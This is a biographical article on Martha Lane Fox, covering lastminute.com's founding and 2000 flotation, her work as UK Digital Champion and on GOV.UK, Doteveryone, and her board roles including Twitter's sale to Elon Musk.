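# Martha Lane Fox: her career from lastminute.com to the House of Lords and technology policy

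## How did Martha Lane Fox build lastminute.com, and what did she do next?

Martha Lane Fox (born 1973) is a British entrepreneur and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. She and Brent Hoberman founded the travel website lastminute.com in 1998 and floated it on the stock market in March 2000. She stepped down as managing director at the end of 2003, and from 2009 to 2013 she was the UK government's Digital Champion, its advocate for getting people and public services online. In March 2013 she entered the Lords as a life peer and became its youngest woman at the time, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Baroness Martha Lane Fox CBE HonFREng*. She sits as a crossbencher, a member independent of any party. She became chancellor of the Open University in 2014, founded the charity Doteveryone in 2015, became president of the British Chambers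 of Commerce in 2022, and in 2026 chaired a taskforce advising the Mayor of London on AI and jobs.

### From Spectrum to a website

Lane Fox and Hoberman met at Spectrum Strategy Consultants, a media and telecoms consultancy. She joined in 1994 after a history degree at Oxford, specialised in pay television and managed teams in Britain and Asia, according to *Form 20-F*, lastminute.com's annual report to the US securities regulator for the year to September 2001. She left in May 1997 and spent eleven months in business development at Carlton Communications, a television company. Hoberman, a senior associate at Spectrum, also worked for an internet service provider and helped to start the auction site QXL.

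The idea for lastminute.com was Hoberman's, as Lane Fox has said repeatedly. In The Gentlewoman's *Martha Lane Fox* (2012), she called it "100 per cent" his. Her part began with turning the idea into a company. In an interview with How Did They Do It, *Martha Lane Fox CBE, Lastminute.com*, she recalled writing the business plan with him, spending a long time raising money, and ringing hotels and airlines "endlessly" for something to sell. They registered the company on 1 April 1998, and the site made its first sales that October.

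lastminute.com sold airline seats, hotel rooms and show tickets that would soon become worthless if nobody bought them. Airlines and hotels hesitated to cut prices publicly, because a visible discount undermines the normal price and harms the brand. lastminute.com gave them a separate outlet and, if a supplier wished, hid the supplier's name until the customer had bought.

In most of these sales the company acted as an agent and took a commission from the supplier. Sometimes it collected the customer's money itself, which could earn it a higher commission. In a small number of cases, mainly entertainment tickets, it bought stock and risked being left with it. It earned a flat fee on restaurant bookings, and advertisers and sponsors paid to reach the site's visitors and the readers of its weekly email. In the year to September 2001 customers spent £124.2 million through the site, from which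 the company made a gross profit of £17.2 million. That was just under £14 for every £100 customers spent, up from less than £7 two years earlier.

With margins like that, the business needed a great many bookings, but it sold only 23,866 items in the year to September 1999, about 65 a day. It was also less automated than it looked. Speaking in the Lords, Lane-Fox (2023), in *Fighting Fraud (Fraud Act 2006 and Digital Fraud Committee Report)*, recalled that in 1999 staff still used a fax machine behind the website. She once found a sheet on it with a customer's credit card details, which she was about to fax to the supplier to confirm the booking, and thought, "Maybe this is not such a good idea". The practice was insecure but made some economic sense. Hoberman later defended the principle to Leo Lewis (2003), in *Lastminute stands the test of time*, arguing that a firm that takes 50 orders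 may as well hire a temp as build a huge server.

Four private equity firms provided lastminute.com's first funding, investing £600,000, and three of them lent a further £350,000. In mid-1999 a second round raised £6 million from a group that included the chipmaker Intel and the venture firm Amadeus Capital Partners. An arm of Morgan Stanley, the investment bank that also advised the company, invested that November alongside existing shareholders. In February 2000, weeks before the flotation, a group of large companies with an interest in travel or entertainment bought shares at $2.16 each, about 133p at the exchange rate the company used. They included the airport operator BAA, the hotel groups Bass and Sheraton, Sony Music and the American discount-travel site Priceline. In all, lastminute.com raised roughly £36 million before the flotation.

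Hoberman was chief executive. Lane Fox, as group managing director, ran much of the company's internal organisation, including hiring and firing. She told The Gentlewoman that one of her worst days there was when she made the whole customer service team redundant to move its work to India, a decision she came to think "was probably a mistake". She also became the company's public face, though neither founder describes this as planned. Hoberman said he had chosen her because she was smart and easy to work with.

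### The flotation of March 2000

The company first set a price range of 190p to 230p a share, below some earlier forecasts. It would issue 33 million new shares, 22 per cent of the enlarged company, and the founders held 20 per cent between them, according to CNNfn's *Lastminute sets IPO terms* (2000). Nine days later, the company raised the range to between 320p and 380p (*lastminute com Announces Change on Price Range*, 2000). The increase reflected demand for the shares, since little about the business can have changed in that time. The Register's *250,000 flock to register for Lastminute shares* (2000) put demand at around £2.3 billion for £115 million of shares, or 20 times the amount on offer. *The Fox outruns the hounds of gloom* (Lewis, 2001) later gave a figure of 47 times.

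lastminute.com sold the shares at 380p, the top of the new range. On 14 March they opened at 535p, as CNNfn's *Lastminute leaps on debut* (2000) reported, and closed at 487.5p, a gain of 28 per cent, according to BBC News' *Lastminute shares close up 28%* (2000). (The Gentlewoman's profile has 511p for the close, but the BBC published its figure the same afternoon and later reports agree with it.)

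Published valuations of the company at flotation range from £345 million to £820 million. Nearly all of them use the same share count, about 150 million, but different share prices.

| Valuation | Price per share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| £345 million | 230p | Top of the first price range, 1 March (CNNfn) |
| £571 million | 380p | Offer price (BBC News) |
| £733 million | 487.5p | Close on the first day (BBC News) |
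| £820 million | about 550p | Peak on the first day (Lewis) |

The Institute of Directors, a British business association, gives another figure, £700 million, in *Six things you need to know about Baroness Martha Lane Fox*. It fits none of these prices, but it is closest to the first-day close and is probably that number rounded down. The company itself received far less than any of these sums, raising £125.4 million before expenses by selling 33 million shares at 380p.

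Nearly 189,000 members of the public had applied for at least £500 of stock each, but each got only 35 shares, costing £133. By the close of the first day, those 35 shares had gained £37.62 before dealing charges, but private investors could not sell for at least a week. The Register (2000) pointed this out that Friday, when the price had already fallen to 382.5p. It touched 240p before the end of the month. The shares reached their low of 18.5p in the autumn of 2001, when the 35 shares were worth £6.47, according to The Independent's *The dot.com that survived and may even make money*.

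### Her departure and the sale to Sabre

The company kept losing money for three years from the start of its flotation year, including £35.8 million in the year to September 2000 and £53.6 million in the following year. It also expanded into Europe by buying Degriftour, a French pioneer of late online bookings. It completed the purchase in October 2000 for £59.8 million, according to the journalist Ian Fraser. Allan Leighton, who had run the supermarket chain Asda, became chairman the same month. Sales through the site then more than tripled, from £34.2 million to £124.2 million, but much of the increase came from the acquisition. If the group had owned Degriftour throughout the earlier year, sales would have grown from about £91 million, a rise of about 36 per cent.

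Lastminute.com made its first annual profit, only £200,000 before tax, in the year to September 2003. On the day the company announced it, Lane Fox said she would step down as managing director (Vaughan-Adams and Verkaik, 2003, *Founder Lane Fox calls it quits*). The shares fell 17 per cent. She told The Register that a full year of profit had always been her ambition and that this was "the right time for me to explore other challenges" (*Martha Lane Fox leaves Lastminute*, 2003). Ian McCaig, the chief operating officer, took over her job. She stayed on the board as a non-executive director, overseeing the managers but no longer running the business day to day.

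In 2002 Lane Fox had said that lastminute.com did not intend to be bought and could buy other companies instead. It made 14 acquisitions in three years. But on 12 May 2005 Sabre, the American travel technology group that owned the booking site Travelocity, announced an agreed offer of 165p a share, or £577 million for all the shares (Sabre, 2005). By then lastminute.com handled £992 million of transactions a year and employed about 2,000 people. It had also just reported a half-year loss of £45 million before tax, according to TravelMole's *Sabre's Travelocity bids £600m for Lastminute.com* (2005), so despite its profit in 2003, it was still unclear whether it could make money steadily. Hoberman was to stay and run the combined European business. The deal closed on 20 July (Sabre, 2005).

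For someone who bought at flotation and held on, the arithmetic runs as follows:

- 35 shares at the offer price of 380p cost £133.00.
- 35 shares at Sabre's 165p brought in £57.75.
- The loss was £75.25, or 57 per cent of the money invested.

The company had paid no dividends by March 2002. Investors who bought at the opening price of 535p on the first day and held their shares to the end lost 69 per cent, while those who bought at the 18.5p low got back almost nine times their stake. The corporate investors of February 2000, who had paid about 133p, would have gained 24 per cent if they had held to the end.

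Investors who bought at the offer price lost more than half their money, even though the company was worth £571 million at that price and £577 million when it was sold. This happened because lastminute.com kept issuing new shares, partly to pay for acquisitions. By 2005 the total, counting options, had grown from about 150 million to roughly 350 million, so each original share represented a much smaller part of the business.

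Lane Fox did better than the public, but not nearly as well as the newspapers supposed. Her stake was worth about £50 million on paper on the first day of trading, and press estimates of her fortune reached £300 million at the height of the boom. The Independent's *Lane Fox cashes in £4.6m slice of her lastminute stake* reports that, after announcing her departure, she sold 2 million shares at 230p for £4.6 million and kept 8 million. At Sabre's price, the remaining shares would have fetched £13.2 million, consistent with the roughly £13 million she told The Gentlewoman she had made from the sale.

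### Hype, losses and survival

Many people criticised the price at the time. Will Hutton, chief executive of the Industrial Society, told the BBC on the day of the float: "Everyone who's buying Lastminute.com today knows that the price is absurd". The accounts support his view. The company's turnover in its last full financial year before the flotation was £195,000, so the offer price valued it at nearly 3,000 times its annual income. In 2003, Lewis faulted Morgan Stanley for the price and the two founders for constantly appearing in public to support the boom. Euromoney's *Equities* ranked the float among the two most notorious mishandled share offers of early 2000.

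Lane Fox replied that the price had been fair and that the company was a victim of the general crash in technology shares, BBC News reported that May. She was right that the crash was general, as QXL fell from 744p to little more than a penny. Buyers did pay more than 380p on the open market that first morning, but what buyers will pay in the last days of a mania is a weak measure of fairness, and the company had raised its price range by two-thirds to meet demand.

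Many small investors lost money, but each lost little. Together they had paid some £25 million for about 6.6 million shares, a fifth of the offer. On the first day they complained about getting too few, and The Irish Times' *Lastminute flotation fails to ignite Footsie* described them as "clearly disappointed" with 35 each. The rationing ended up limiting their losses, since an applicant who had received the full £500 minimum and held on until 2005 would have lost about £283 instead of £75.

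They directed much of their anger at Lane Fox. She told The Gentlewoman that she received between 3,500 and 4,000 hostile emails in the month after the float, and that one newspaper columnist wrote that she and Hoberman should be assassinated. A radio interviewer asked how it felt to be the most hated woman in Britain. Even favourable coverage tended to be about her looks, and The Register (2000) nicknamed her "Fast Lane Foxy" in a report on the founders' pay rises. Some papers cut Hoberman out of photographs of the pair, which upset her most. But she admitted to Lewis in 2001 that she had "played the publicity for all I could get". An analyst quoted by The Independent in 2002 thought the free coverage had let the company spend less on marketing.

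In its defence, lastminute.com survived, whereas Boo.com, the fashion retailer journalists often compared it to, went out of business in May 2000 after spending $135 million in 18 months. By the end of 2002, lastminute.com's shares were the best performer in the FTSE 250, the index of Britain's medium-sized listed companies. Lane Fox put this down to a good idea and thrift. She said the founders had made their first £600,000 last and "had no problem resisting the urge to spend" the flotation money.

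The claim of thrift is easier to believe about the early days than about what followed. Net cash fell from £103.7 million to £46.6 million in the year to September 2001, and the cash paid for Degriftour accounts for only £21.4 million of that fall. The company could spend at this rate because it had sold its shares four days after the American technology market peaked. A month later it might have raised very little. The investors who overpaid at 380p a share financed the years in which the business learned to cover its costs. Lane Fox has come close to acknowledging this. *After a near-fatal accident, how this tech entrepreneur changed her life* (Zillman, 2015) quotes her as saying she had had "immense luck with lastminute.com".

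### Lucky Voice and Antigone

The press expected her to take a senior job at the department store Selfridges, but before she had taken any new post, a car crash in Morocco in May 2004 put her in hospital for most of two years. She was still in hospital in 2005 when she and Nick Thistleton founded Lucky Voice, a chain of karaoke bars where customers sing to their friends in a private room they have booked, rather than on the usual pub stage. The company later sold a home karaoke machine.

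In 2007, when she also joined the board of the retailer Marks and Spencer, she set up Antigone, a trust that makes grants to charities based in the UK. It is named after the heroine of Greek tragedy who defies a king to bury her brother. She has rejected the idea that the trust was a consequence of the crash, and her earlier work and interests support this. She wrote to prisoners throughout school and university, considered becoming a prison governor when she graduated, and in 2002, while still running lastminute.com, became a founding trustee of the human rights charity Reprieve. The sale to Sabre gave her the money to do more of this and the freedom to take on public work, which began in 2009 when the government asked her to be its Digital Champion.

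## What did she do as UK Digital Champion, and why did she found Doteveryone?

As Digital Champion, Lane Fox ran a national campaign to get people online and wrote the review that led the government to replace its main website. Gordon Brown's Labour government first appointed her Champion for Digital Inclusion in June 2009, to help people gain the access, skills and confidence to use the internet. David Cameron's Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition kept her on a year later and widened the job.

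### An appointment by two governments

Lord Carter, the communications minister, announced her appointment at the launch of the Digital Britain report. She was to serve for two years with a task force of ten advisers from bodies such as the BBC, BT and Barnsley Council, according to WiredGov's *Announcement of Champion for Digital Inclusion* (2009). The government counted 17 million people as offline and wanted her to speak for the 6 million of them who were also socially excluded. The post paid £30,000 a year for two days' work a week, Scott reported in *Dot com's Lane Fox becomes digital champion*.

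Her work on public services also began under Labour, in March 2010, when Sir Gus O'Donnell, the cabinet secretary, made her an adviser on a planned Digital Public Services Unit. The unit would sit in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and have "strong financial levers" to make other departments improve their online services. The coalition dropped it soon after taking office. Alexander (2010) interviewed her for Civil Service World that June, when she had just returned from Downing Street, and reported that her campaigning job was safe and her advisory role was "still evolving".

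Days later Cameron named her UK Digital Champion. According to *Martha Lane Fox appointed UK Digital Champion* (2010), her job now included making public services cheaper and more convenient by moving them to the internet, as well as getting people online. She also joined the board that oversaw the government's efficiency programme.

### Race Online 2012

Her campaign, Race Online 2012, took its name and deadline from the London Olympics. Its *Manifesto for a Networked Nation* (2010) put the number of adults who had never used the internet at 10 million, more than a fifth of the population. The campaign aimed to get "as many people as possible" online by the end of 2012, and everyone of working age online by the end of that Parliament, in 2015. After that, nobody should retire without web skills.

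The 2012 goal had no number, so people interpreted it differently. Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, praised the aim of a "100 per cent connected" country by 2012. In a video message at a later campaign event, Cameron repeated "as many people as possible". Ellen Helsper of the London School of Economics objected that he explained neither what being online meant nor what the government would do about it.

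The campaign worked mainly by asking other organisations for pledges. Comet, an electrical retailer, promised to get 50,000 pensioners online through training in its shops and a free DVD. By July 2010 more than 400 partners had promised to help over 1.5 million people, and by 2011 there were 1,100 partners. That was far short of an early aim of 10,000 commercial partners, which Retail Week had reported when only nine had signed up.

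Among people who had never been online, 59 per cent saw no reason to be, 22 per cent said they lacked the skills and 14 per cent said it cost too much. Advertisements for faster broadband would not persuade someone who saw no use for the internet, so the campaign worked through shops, charities and employers. It had found that people learned best from a friend or someone they trusted, starting with a subject they already cared about. The manifesto also called on the government to expect people of working age to apply for benefits online, with help for those who needed it.

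The manifesto cited the accountancy firm PwC, which estimated that getting everyone online would be worth at least £22 billion to the economy. It also said that households missed out on average savings of £560 a year by staying offline. For 3.6 million low-income households, it gave total savings of just over £1 billion, which works out at about £280 each, or half the average.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began a quarterly count in 2011 because Race Online needed more frequent figures than the official annual survey provided, according to the ONS's *Internet Access Quarterly Update* (2014). TalkTalk's *UK Digital Champion, Martha Lane Fox launches new partnership, Go ON UK*, Age UK's *Internet not used by most over-75s* (2012) and a report by The Register also include results from that count.

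| Period | Adults who had never used the internet |
|---|---|
| July 2010 (manifesto estimate) | 10 million |
| October to December 2011 | 8.2 million |
| July to September 2012 | 7.63 million |
| October to December 2012 | 7.42 million |
| October to December 2013 | 6.7 million |

The campaign fell far short if its target was a fully connected country, since about 15 per cent of adults had still never been online at the end of 2012. But the number of people who had never been online fell by more than 1.5 million, the figure in the partners' pledges, if that was the target. In April 2012 Lane Fox spoke of more than 2 million new people online.

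It is much harder to say how many of them the campaign reached. The 10 million figure came from a different source, so the first drop in the table may be partly due to differences in measurement. In the official series, the number of people who had never been online fell by about 780,000 during 2012 and by 732,000 during 2013, after Race Online had closed. If the campaign had greatly sped up the decline, the difference between the two years should have been larger, although its successor was running in the second year. Some of the fall must also reflect deaths, because nearly half of those who had never been online were 75 or older.

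### "Revolution not evolution"

Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, asked Lane Fox in 2010 to review Directgov, the website the government had launched in 2004 to provide access to its information and services in one place. The consultancy Transform interviewed more than 50 leaders from business and the public sector for her without charge. She also gathered an informal group of advisers from organisations including the BBC, Google and Marks and Spencer. She sent Maude her conclusions on 14 October, in a letter rather than a full report. In *Directgov 2010 and beyond*, Lane Fox (2010) made four recommendations, which she said were not an implementation plan.

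She recommended that Directgov become the front end for all online transactions between government and people or businesses, with the power to make departments improve them. She gave the example of student loans, where people who applied online still had to print and sign a 30-page document. Small expert teams would help departments with the first digital-only services and challenge any legal or policy rule that got in the way. She estimated that moving 30 per cent of contacts with public services online would save more than £1.3 billion a year before costs, rising to £2.2 billion at 50 per cent.

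Lane Fox recommended that government departments open their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one computer system use another, so that companies and charities could offer government services on their own sites. The tax authority already did this, and more than 100 commercial programs and websites could deal with it directly. A student might one day apply for a loan through a social network, reassured by a "Powered by Directgov" badge.

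She recommended that a new central team control what users saw across all government websites. Departments would close their own sites and write only what the team commissioned for a single site with one internet address. The government already planned to cut its web spending from about £560 million a year to £200 million, and she thought it might eventually fall below £100 million. She did not want to push everyone through one home page, because only 12 per cent of Directgov's users arrived that way and most came from search engines or links.

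A new chief executive for digital, based in the Cabinet Office, should have "absolute authority" over the user experience of all government online services and the power to direct all online spending.

Maude replied on 23 November that he was "minded to accept" the proposals in full, subject to consulting colleagues (Maude, 2010, *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*). He began recruiting a head of digital at once and told officials to draw up a timetable for moving transactions to Directgov. He agreed to a single website only in principle and put off the final decision.

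### Who built the Government Digital Service

Lane Fox proposed a central team with a powerful head, and ministers and civil servants created the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built GOV.UK. Many biographies say that she "set up" GDS herself. Brown's abandoned unit would have had much the same purpose. She revived the idea in her letter, under a government that had just rejected it, and added the plan for a single website. The promise of savings probably helped, as the coalition was cutting public spending.

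Chris Chant, a civil servant, took charge of the new organisation that November. He asked Tom Loosemore, who had helped Lane Fox with the review, to find a team and told him to "get the people you need", according to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010*. Loosemore's team built a prototype in 12 weeks for £261,000, based on the 100 things that users most needed to do, and released it to the public in May 2011, according to *A GDS Story 2011*. That month the Cabinet Office named Mike Bracken, from the publisher of the Guardian, as its executive director for digital. He ran GDS when it formally opened in December and when GOV.UK replaced Directgov and Business Link, the government's site for companies, on 17 October 2012. The new site received 1.13 million visits on its first day, according to *A GDS Story 2012*.

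Directgov's staff deserve some of the credit. They had been closing hundreds of government websites before the review. Sarah Richards, who became GOV.UK's head of content design, later wrote that GOV.UK could not have appeared so quickly without Directgov.

The government carried out Lane Fox's recommendation for a single website more fully than any other, though it used neither of the two addresses she had suggested. She had wanted departments to write only what the centre commissioned, but GDS gave departmental staff a publishing system that let them add and maintain pages themselves.

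Bracken never had "absolute authority" either. Departments needed cabinet-level approval for digital spending, and his team advised on those decisions. He could also keep a poor service off the new website. He told Brecknell (2011) that he did not want to use such powers and preferred to send his own people to help. GDS picked 25 transactional services to redesign from end to end. By March 2015, 15 were live and five more were in public trials, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017). The government moved more slowly on opening services to outside organisations, which was still on its to-do list in November 2012.

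Bracken (2013) wrote in *Thank you, Martha* that Lane Fox's report gave the government "the impetus to assemble this team" and gave the team its mandate. From April 2012 she also chaired a Digital Advisory Board, whose job was to challenge the government to improve its services (Lane Fox, 2012, *Introducing the Digital Advisory Board*).

### What GOV.UK saved

At the launch, Maude said GOV.UK would cost taxpayers up to £70 million a year less than the services it replaced, according to the government's press release, *GOV.UK* (2012). The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, later checked a claim that GOV.UK had saved more than £60 million in the financial year 2013-14. In *The 2013-14 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2014), it judged the evidence well documented and the baselines reasonable. GDS claimed savings of £61.5 million for the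 following year.

That is good evidence of a saving, but a much smaller one than Lane Fox had hoped for. Cutting web spending from £560 million to below £100 million would have saved more than £460 million a year. However, the two figures do not cover exactly the same costs, and she had warned that the savings would take time.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) often quoted far bigger totals. *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015) credited just over £600 million of the £1.7 billion to GDS's own work. About a tenth of GDS's share came from GOV.UK, and £391 million came from GDS's controls on other departments' technology spending. The National Audit Office trusted the savings from these controls less. Its report *The 2012-13 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2013) pointed out that GDS had measured its savings that year against planned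 spending, so nobody could be sure they would materialise. A year later, the office still found the checks on savings from GDS's controls weaker than those on most other claims.

By 2017, according to the auditors, GDS had "successfully reshaped" how government approached technology, but its role had become unclear. Of the 22 redesigned services with usable data, only 12 had benefits that outweighed their costs. Verify, its system for proving identity online, was hard for some people to use, and departments were slow to adopt it. Lane Fox did not manage any of these projects, but they suggest that a central team could replace websites much more easily than it could change the services behind them, where she had expected the bigger savings in her letter.

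### Go ON UK and her resignation

In April 2012 Go ON UK, a charity chaired by Lane Fox, replaced Race Online. Its seven founders were Age UK, the BBC, the Big Lottery Fund, the energy company E.ON, Lloyds Banking Group, the Post Office and TalkTalk, and they agreed to cover its core costs for three years. Race Online had concentrated on getting individuals online for the first time. Go ON UK also set out to help small businesses and charities, when only 14 per cent of small and medium-sized firms sold anything online. The Government Digital Service's *Race Online 2012 hands the baton to Go ON UK* (2012) described the larger aim as making Britain one of the world's most digitally capable nations.

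Lane Fox resigned as Digital Champion in a letter to Cameron dated 20 November 2013, which the government published nine days later, so biographies that give 2014 are wrong. In the letter (Lane Fox, 2013, *UK Digital Champion*), she wrote that her report "led to the creation" of GDS, a more careful claim than many of her biographers make. She also wrote that Race Online had helped "millions more people online", a stronger claim than the figures support. She said she would concentrate on digital skills at Go ON UK and remain "a critical friend from the House of Lords". She returned to advising the government on digital services in 2024.

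### The Dimbleby Lecture

By the end of 2013, 87 per cent of British adults had used the internet, so the question of who controlled it affected far more people than how to get online. Lane Fox spoke about that control in the BBC's annual Richard Dimbleby Lecture on 30 March 2015.

Lane Fox called for "a new national institution" to make Britain "the most digital nation on the planet". In *Dot Everyone* (Lane Fox, 2015), she argued that the values of the internet had always come from a dialogue between private companies and public bodies, but that the balance had tipped too far towards the companies. In a passage quoted in the blog post *See a future in Dot Everybody*, she said Britain was letting "big commercial technology platforms" shape much of its digital life and dominate debate on subjects from online privacy to the design of cities. A public body could speak for everyone else, which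 explains the name Dot Everyone, a reply to "dot com".

The institution would teach people about the internet, give women a central role in the technology sector and help the country with the moral questions that technology raised. She promised it would have "no grey suits, no dusty buildings", according to UKTN's *Martha Lane Fox launches Change.org petition for a digital public space* (2015). She started a petition asking the Prime Minister to create it.

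Lane Fox's main evidence that Britain could do this was the BBC, which she said ran the only British website among the world's 100 most visited. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the BBC already had a huge audience, a famous name and a guaranteed income when it went online, and a new body would have had none of these.

Donald Clark, who writes about technology and learning, thought the idea was a mistake. In *Martha Lane Fox's Dimbleby idea* (2015), he complained that the British always recommend an institution when in doubt, and he quoted the entrepreneur Steve Rayson as saying that America had not come to dominate the internet by setting one up. This is a fair reply to the hope of becoming the most digital nation, but it does not answer her worry about privacy and ethics, since the companies that dominate the internet have little reason to question their own power. Neylon, in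 *everyone or .science*, was more sympathetic and called the speech a "politely impassioned call for radical (yet moderate) action", though he noted that Lane Fox was arguably part of the establishment herself.

### Doteveryone

Lane Fox founded Doteveryone that year. In *3 years on and lots has happened*, a message to the people who had signed the petition, Lane Fox (2018) wrote that the institution they had asked for "actually exists". The petition, signed by more than 10,600 people, had called for a public institution created by the government. Doteveryone was instead a charity and think tank, so it could publish research and try to persuade people but had no official powers.

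In a text reposted by Bellan in *DOT EVERYONE*, Doteveryone described itself as "fighting for a fairer internet" that everyone could understand and help to shape. Its aim differed from Race Online's. A person may shop and bank online with ease and still not know what a company does with their data, or how to complain when an automated decision goes wrong. Doteveryone called this kind of knowledge "digital understanding", and Lane Fox later led a Lords debate on it. She also told the Lords that 63 per cent of UK adults did not trust technology.

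Doteveryone found a similar unease in a survey it published in 2018. Half of the respondents said the internet had made life a lot better for people like them, but only 12 per cent thought it had had a very positive effect on society. People could evidently value the internet for themselves and still doubt its effect on everyone else, so teaching more people to use it would not resolve those doubts.

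The charity therefore turned its attention to technology companies and policymakers. It ran a mentoring scheme to improve MPs' knowledge of digital technology, and it encouraged companies to think about the harm a product might do before they released it. In 2018 it proposed an Office for Responsible Technology, a new public body that would help existing regulators keep up with digital technology, give the public and politicians better evidence about its effects, and help people harmed by it get redress. Doteveryone closed in 2020.

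## What has she done as a company director, university chancellor and business leader?

Since leaving lastminute.com, Lane Fox has mostly helped to oversee organisations that other people run. She has sat on the boards of at least seven other companies, served as chancellor, or ceremonial head, of the Open University for more than a decade, and represented businesses as president of the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC). Her most contentious post was as a director of Twitter, which she joined the year after founding the charity Doteveryone. For about four years she chaired Doteveryone while sitting on the board of Twitter, one of the companies the charity hoped to influence.

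### Company boards

Lane Fox was a non-executive director of Marks and Spencer from 2007 to 2016, and in the late 2000s she sat on the board of Channel 4, the publicly owned television broadcaster. Biographies disagree about which of her later posts she still holds. Members of the Lords must register their outside interests, and the dates below come from Consolidate's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho*, a copy of her entries. The first date for each post is when she registered it, which may be a few weeks after she took it up.

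| Company | Business | Registered | End date in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Social network | April 2016 | November 2022 |
| Chanel | Fashion house | June 2018 | None |
| WeTransfer (as chair) | Sending large files online | July 2020 | August 2024 |
| Multiverse | Apprenticeships and skills | September 2024 | None |
| British Airways | Airline | October 2024 | None |

The register shows that she has left WeTransfer, although some biographies still list it as a current post. It is weaker evidence that she remains at the three companies listed without an end date, because it also gives no end date for her BCC presidency, which is certainly over.

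Lane Fox was at the Dutch company WeTransfer when it planned what would have been her second flotation. It cancelled the Amsterdam share sale in January 2022, blaming volatile markets. The Italian software company Bending Spoons bought WeTransfer in July 2024, and she left the following month. She has since taken on advisory work, including for the Lakestar Resilience Fund, which invests in companies meant to make European societies more resilient.

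### A Twitter director in the Lords

In a January 2018 Lords debate about news on social media, Lane Fox explained why she had joined Twitter's board and what she had learned on it. She introduced herself as "Judas" because of her directorship, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record. She said she was an avid user of Twitter, and that when she became Digital Champion it had led her to community groups working on digital inclusion that she hadn't known about.

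She wanted Parliament to stop treating technology companies as if they were all alike. Twitter had 350 million users, she said, but fewer than 3,000 staff and no profit, while Google had $70 billion on its balance sheet. This was a fair point, and a convenient one for a director of the smaller company. (Twitter announced its first quarterly profit four weeks later.)

She also called for more women at the top of these companies. She had been only the second woman to join Twitter's board, Facebook had two women directors, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had one. She argued that companies would not deal with the "incredibly unpleasant behaviours" on their sites until more women worked there as directors and engineers. Her own presence on Twitter's board had not been enough, and two months later Amnesty International accused the company of failing to protect women from abuse.

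Her last lesson was about foreign governments. She thought Russia, China and North Korea were among the few countries that understood the internet, and that Britain was a "minnow" beside them. She said the European technology sector was only 7 per cent the size of America's.

In a debate on the future of journalism in February 2020, Lane Fox described herself as "entirely conflicted" because she was a Twitter director and advised media start-ups. She then said that £10 million of funding for innovation in news was "10 times too little" and praised two of the start-ups she worked with. Listeners could take her declared interests into account, but she was still asking for more money for a field in which she had a stake.

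### The sale to Elon Musk

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, disclosed in early April 2022 that he had bought about 9 per cent of Twitter. He agreed to join its board, changed his mind, and on 14 April announced an offer for the whole company at $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. That was 38 per cent above the share price before he revealed his stake.

The board first responded with a "poison pill", a rule that would let other shareholders buy new stock cheaply if anyone acquired 15 per cent of the company without its consent. Musk then showed that he had the money. On 25 April the directors, including Lane Fox, unanimously accepted his offer.

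Technology shares were falling by then, and Musk soon tried to get out of the deal. In May he said it was on hold while he checked how many of Twitter's accounts were fake. On 8 July he said he was withdrawing and accused the company of breaking the agreement, and Twitter's shares fell to about $33. Four days later Twitter sued him in Delaware, where it was incorporated, asking the court to make him complete the purchase. Shareholders approved the sale in September.

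In early October, two weeks before the trial was due to start, Musk offered to pay the original price after all. He completed the purchase on 27 October. Under the merger agreement, all nine directors lost their seats and Musk became the sole director, so Lane Fox's time on the board ended about a month before the date in the Lords register.

Under Delaware law, directors who decide to sell a company for cash must seek the best price reasonably available, because the shareholders will have no further stake in it. By that standard Twitter's board did very well. Shareholders received about two-thirds more than the roughly $33 a share their stock would have been worth if the board had let Musk abandon the deal in July.

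Many people thought this was the wrong standard for a company that shaped political debate around the world. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, had said in April that it assessed the bid with "a deliberate focus on value, certainty, and financing", criteria that did not include the interests of Twitter's users. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Anna Toniolo argued that Twitter's leaders had bargained for the shareholders and themselves, and had done little to protect employees or the values the company had long professed. Musk dismissed about half the staff within days of taking over.

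A board's duty to get the best price for shareholders applies only once it has decided to sell. The board's defenders are right that its duty to shareholders left it no choice in the later stages, but in April the directors could lawfully have refused on the ground that Twitter was worth more on its own. Its shares had traded above $70 in 2021, so they could have made that argument, although it would have looked worse with every month that the market fell.

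The nine directors would have found it much harder to reject Musk's offer on the grounds that they did not trust him with a public forum. Delaware law lets directors consider employees, users and others, but only if shareholders also stand to benefit. Critics of the sale are therefore objecting to company law as well as to the directors' decision.

### Boards that do not say no

Four years later, in *Men who make their own rules*, Lane Fox (2026) asked why boards and governments had become so bad at refusing powerful founders. She published the essay on 13 November, in the week that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which had gone 33 years without a chair of its board. She argued that companies come to let one man do as he likes through "hundreds of small accommodations", without anyone intending it, because investors are slow to challenge someone who has made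 them rich and directors fear losing the person on whom the company's value seems to depend.

She thought politicians had picked up the same habit. They court founders for investment, treat commercial success as proof of good judgement about almost everything, and end up depending on companies they are supposed to regulate. The public cannot opt out of the information systems such founders control as easily as an employee who no longer trusts the boss can resign.

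Twitter does not fit this argument well. Lane Fox writes only one sentence about her own experience of the sale, calling it an education she "would not recommend but would not swap". Musk had not founded Twitter, and when its directors stood up to him, it was to make him buy the company. She now objects to his control of "a platform central to political debate". She had already told the Lords in January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Rules-based International Order* (2025), that his dominance showed "the dangers of concentrated power in unregulated domains". More independent directors might restrain a founder who already runs a company, but they would probably not have stopped Musk from buying Twitter, since the nine who sold it to him were largely independent of him and had a duty to consider his price.

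### Chancellor of the Open University

The Open University's governing bodies appointed Lane Fox chancellor in March 2014, to succeed the film producer Lord Puttnam. The role suited someone who had campaigned for digital inclusion, because the university teaches mostly at a distance and asks for no entry qualifications for most of its courses. She said she "can't wait to start meeting students", according to Silicon UK's *Martha Lane-Fox Named Chancellor Of The Open University*. She formally became the university's sixth chancellor at a degree ceremony in Milton Keynes that September (The Org's *Baroness Lane-Fox*).

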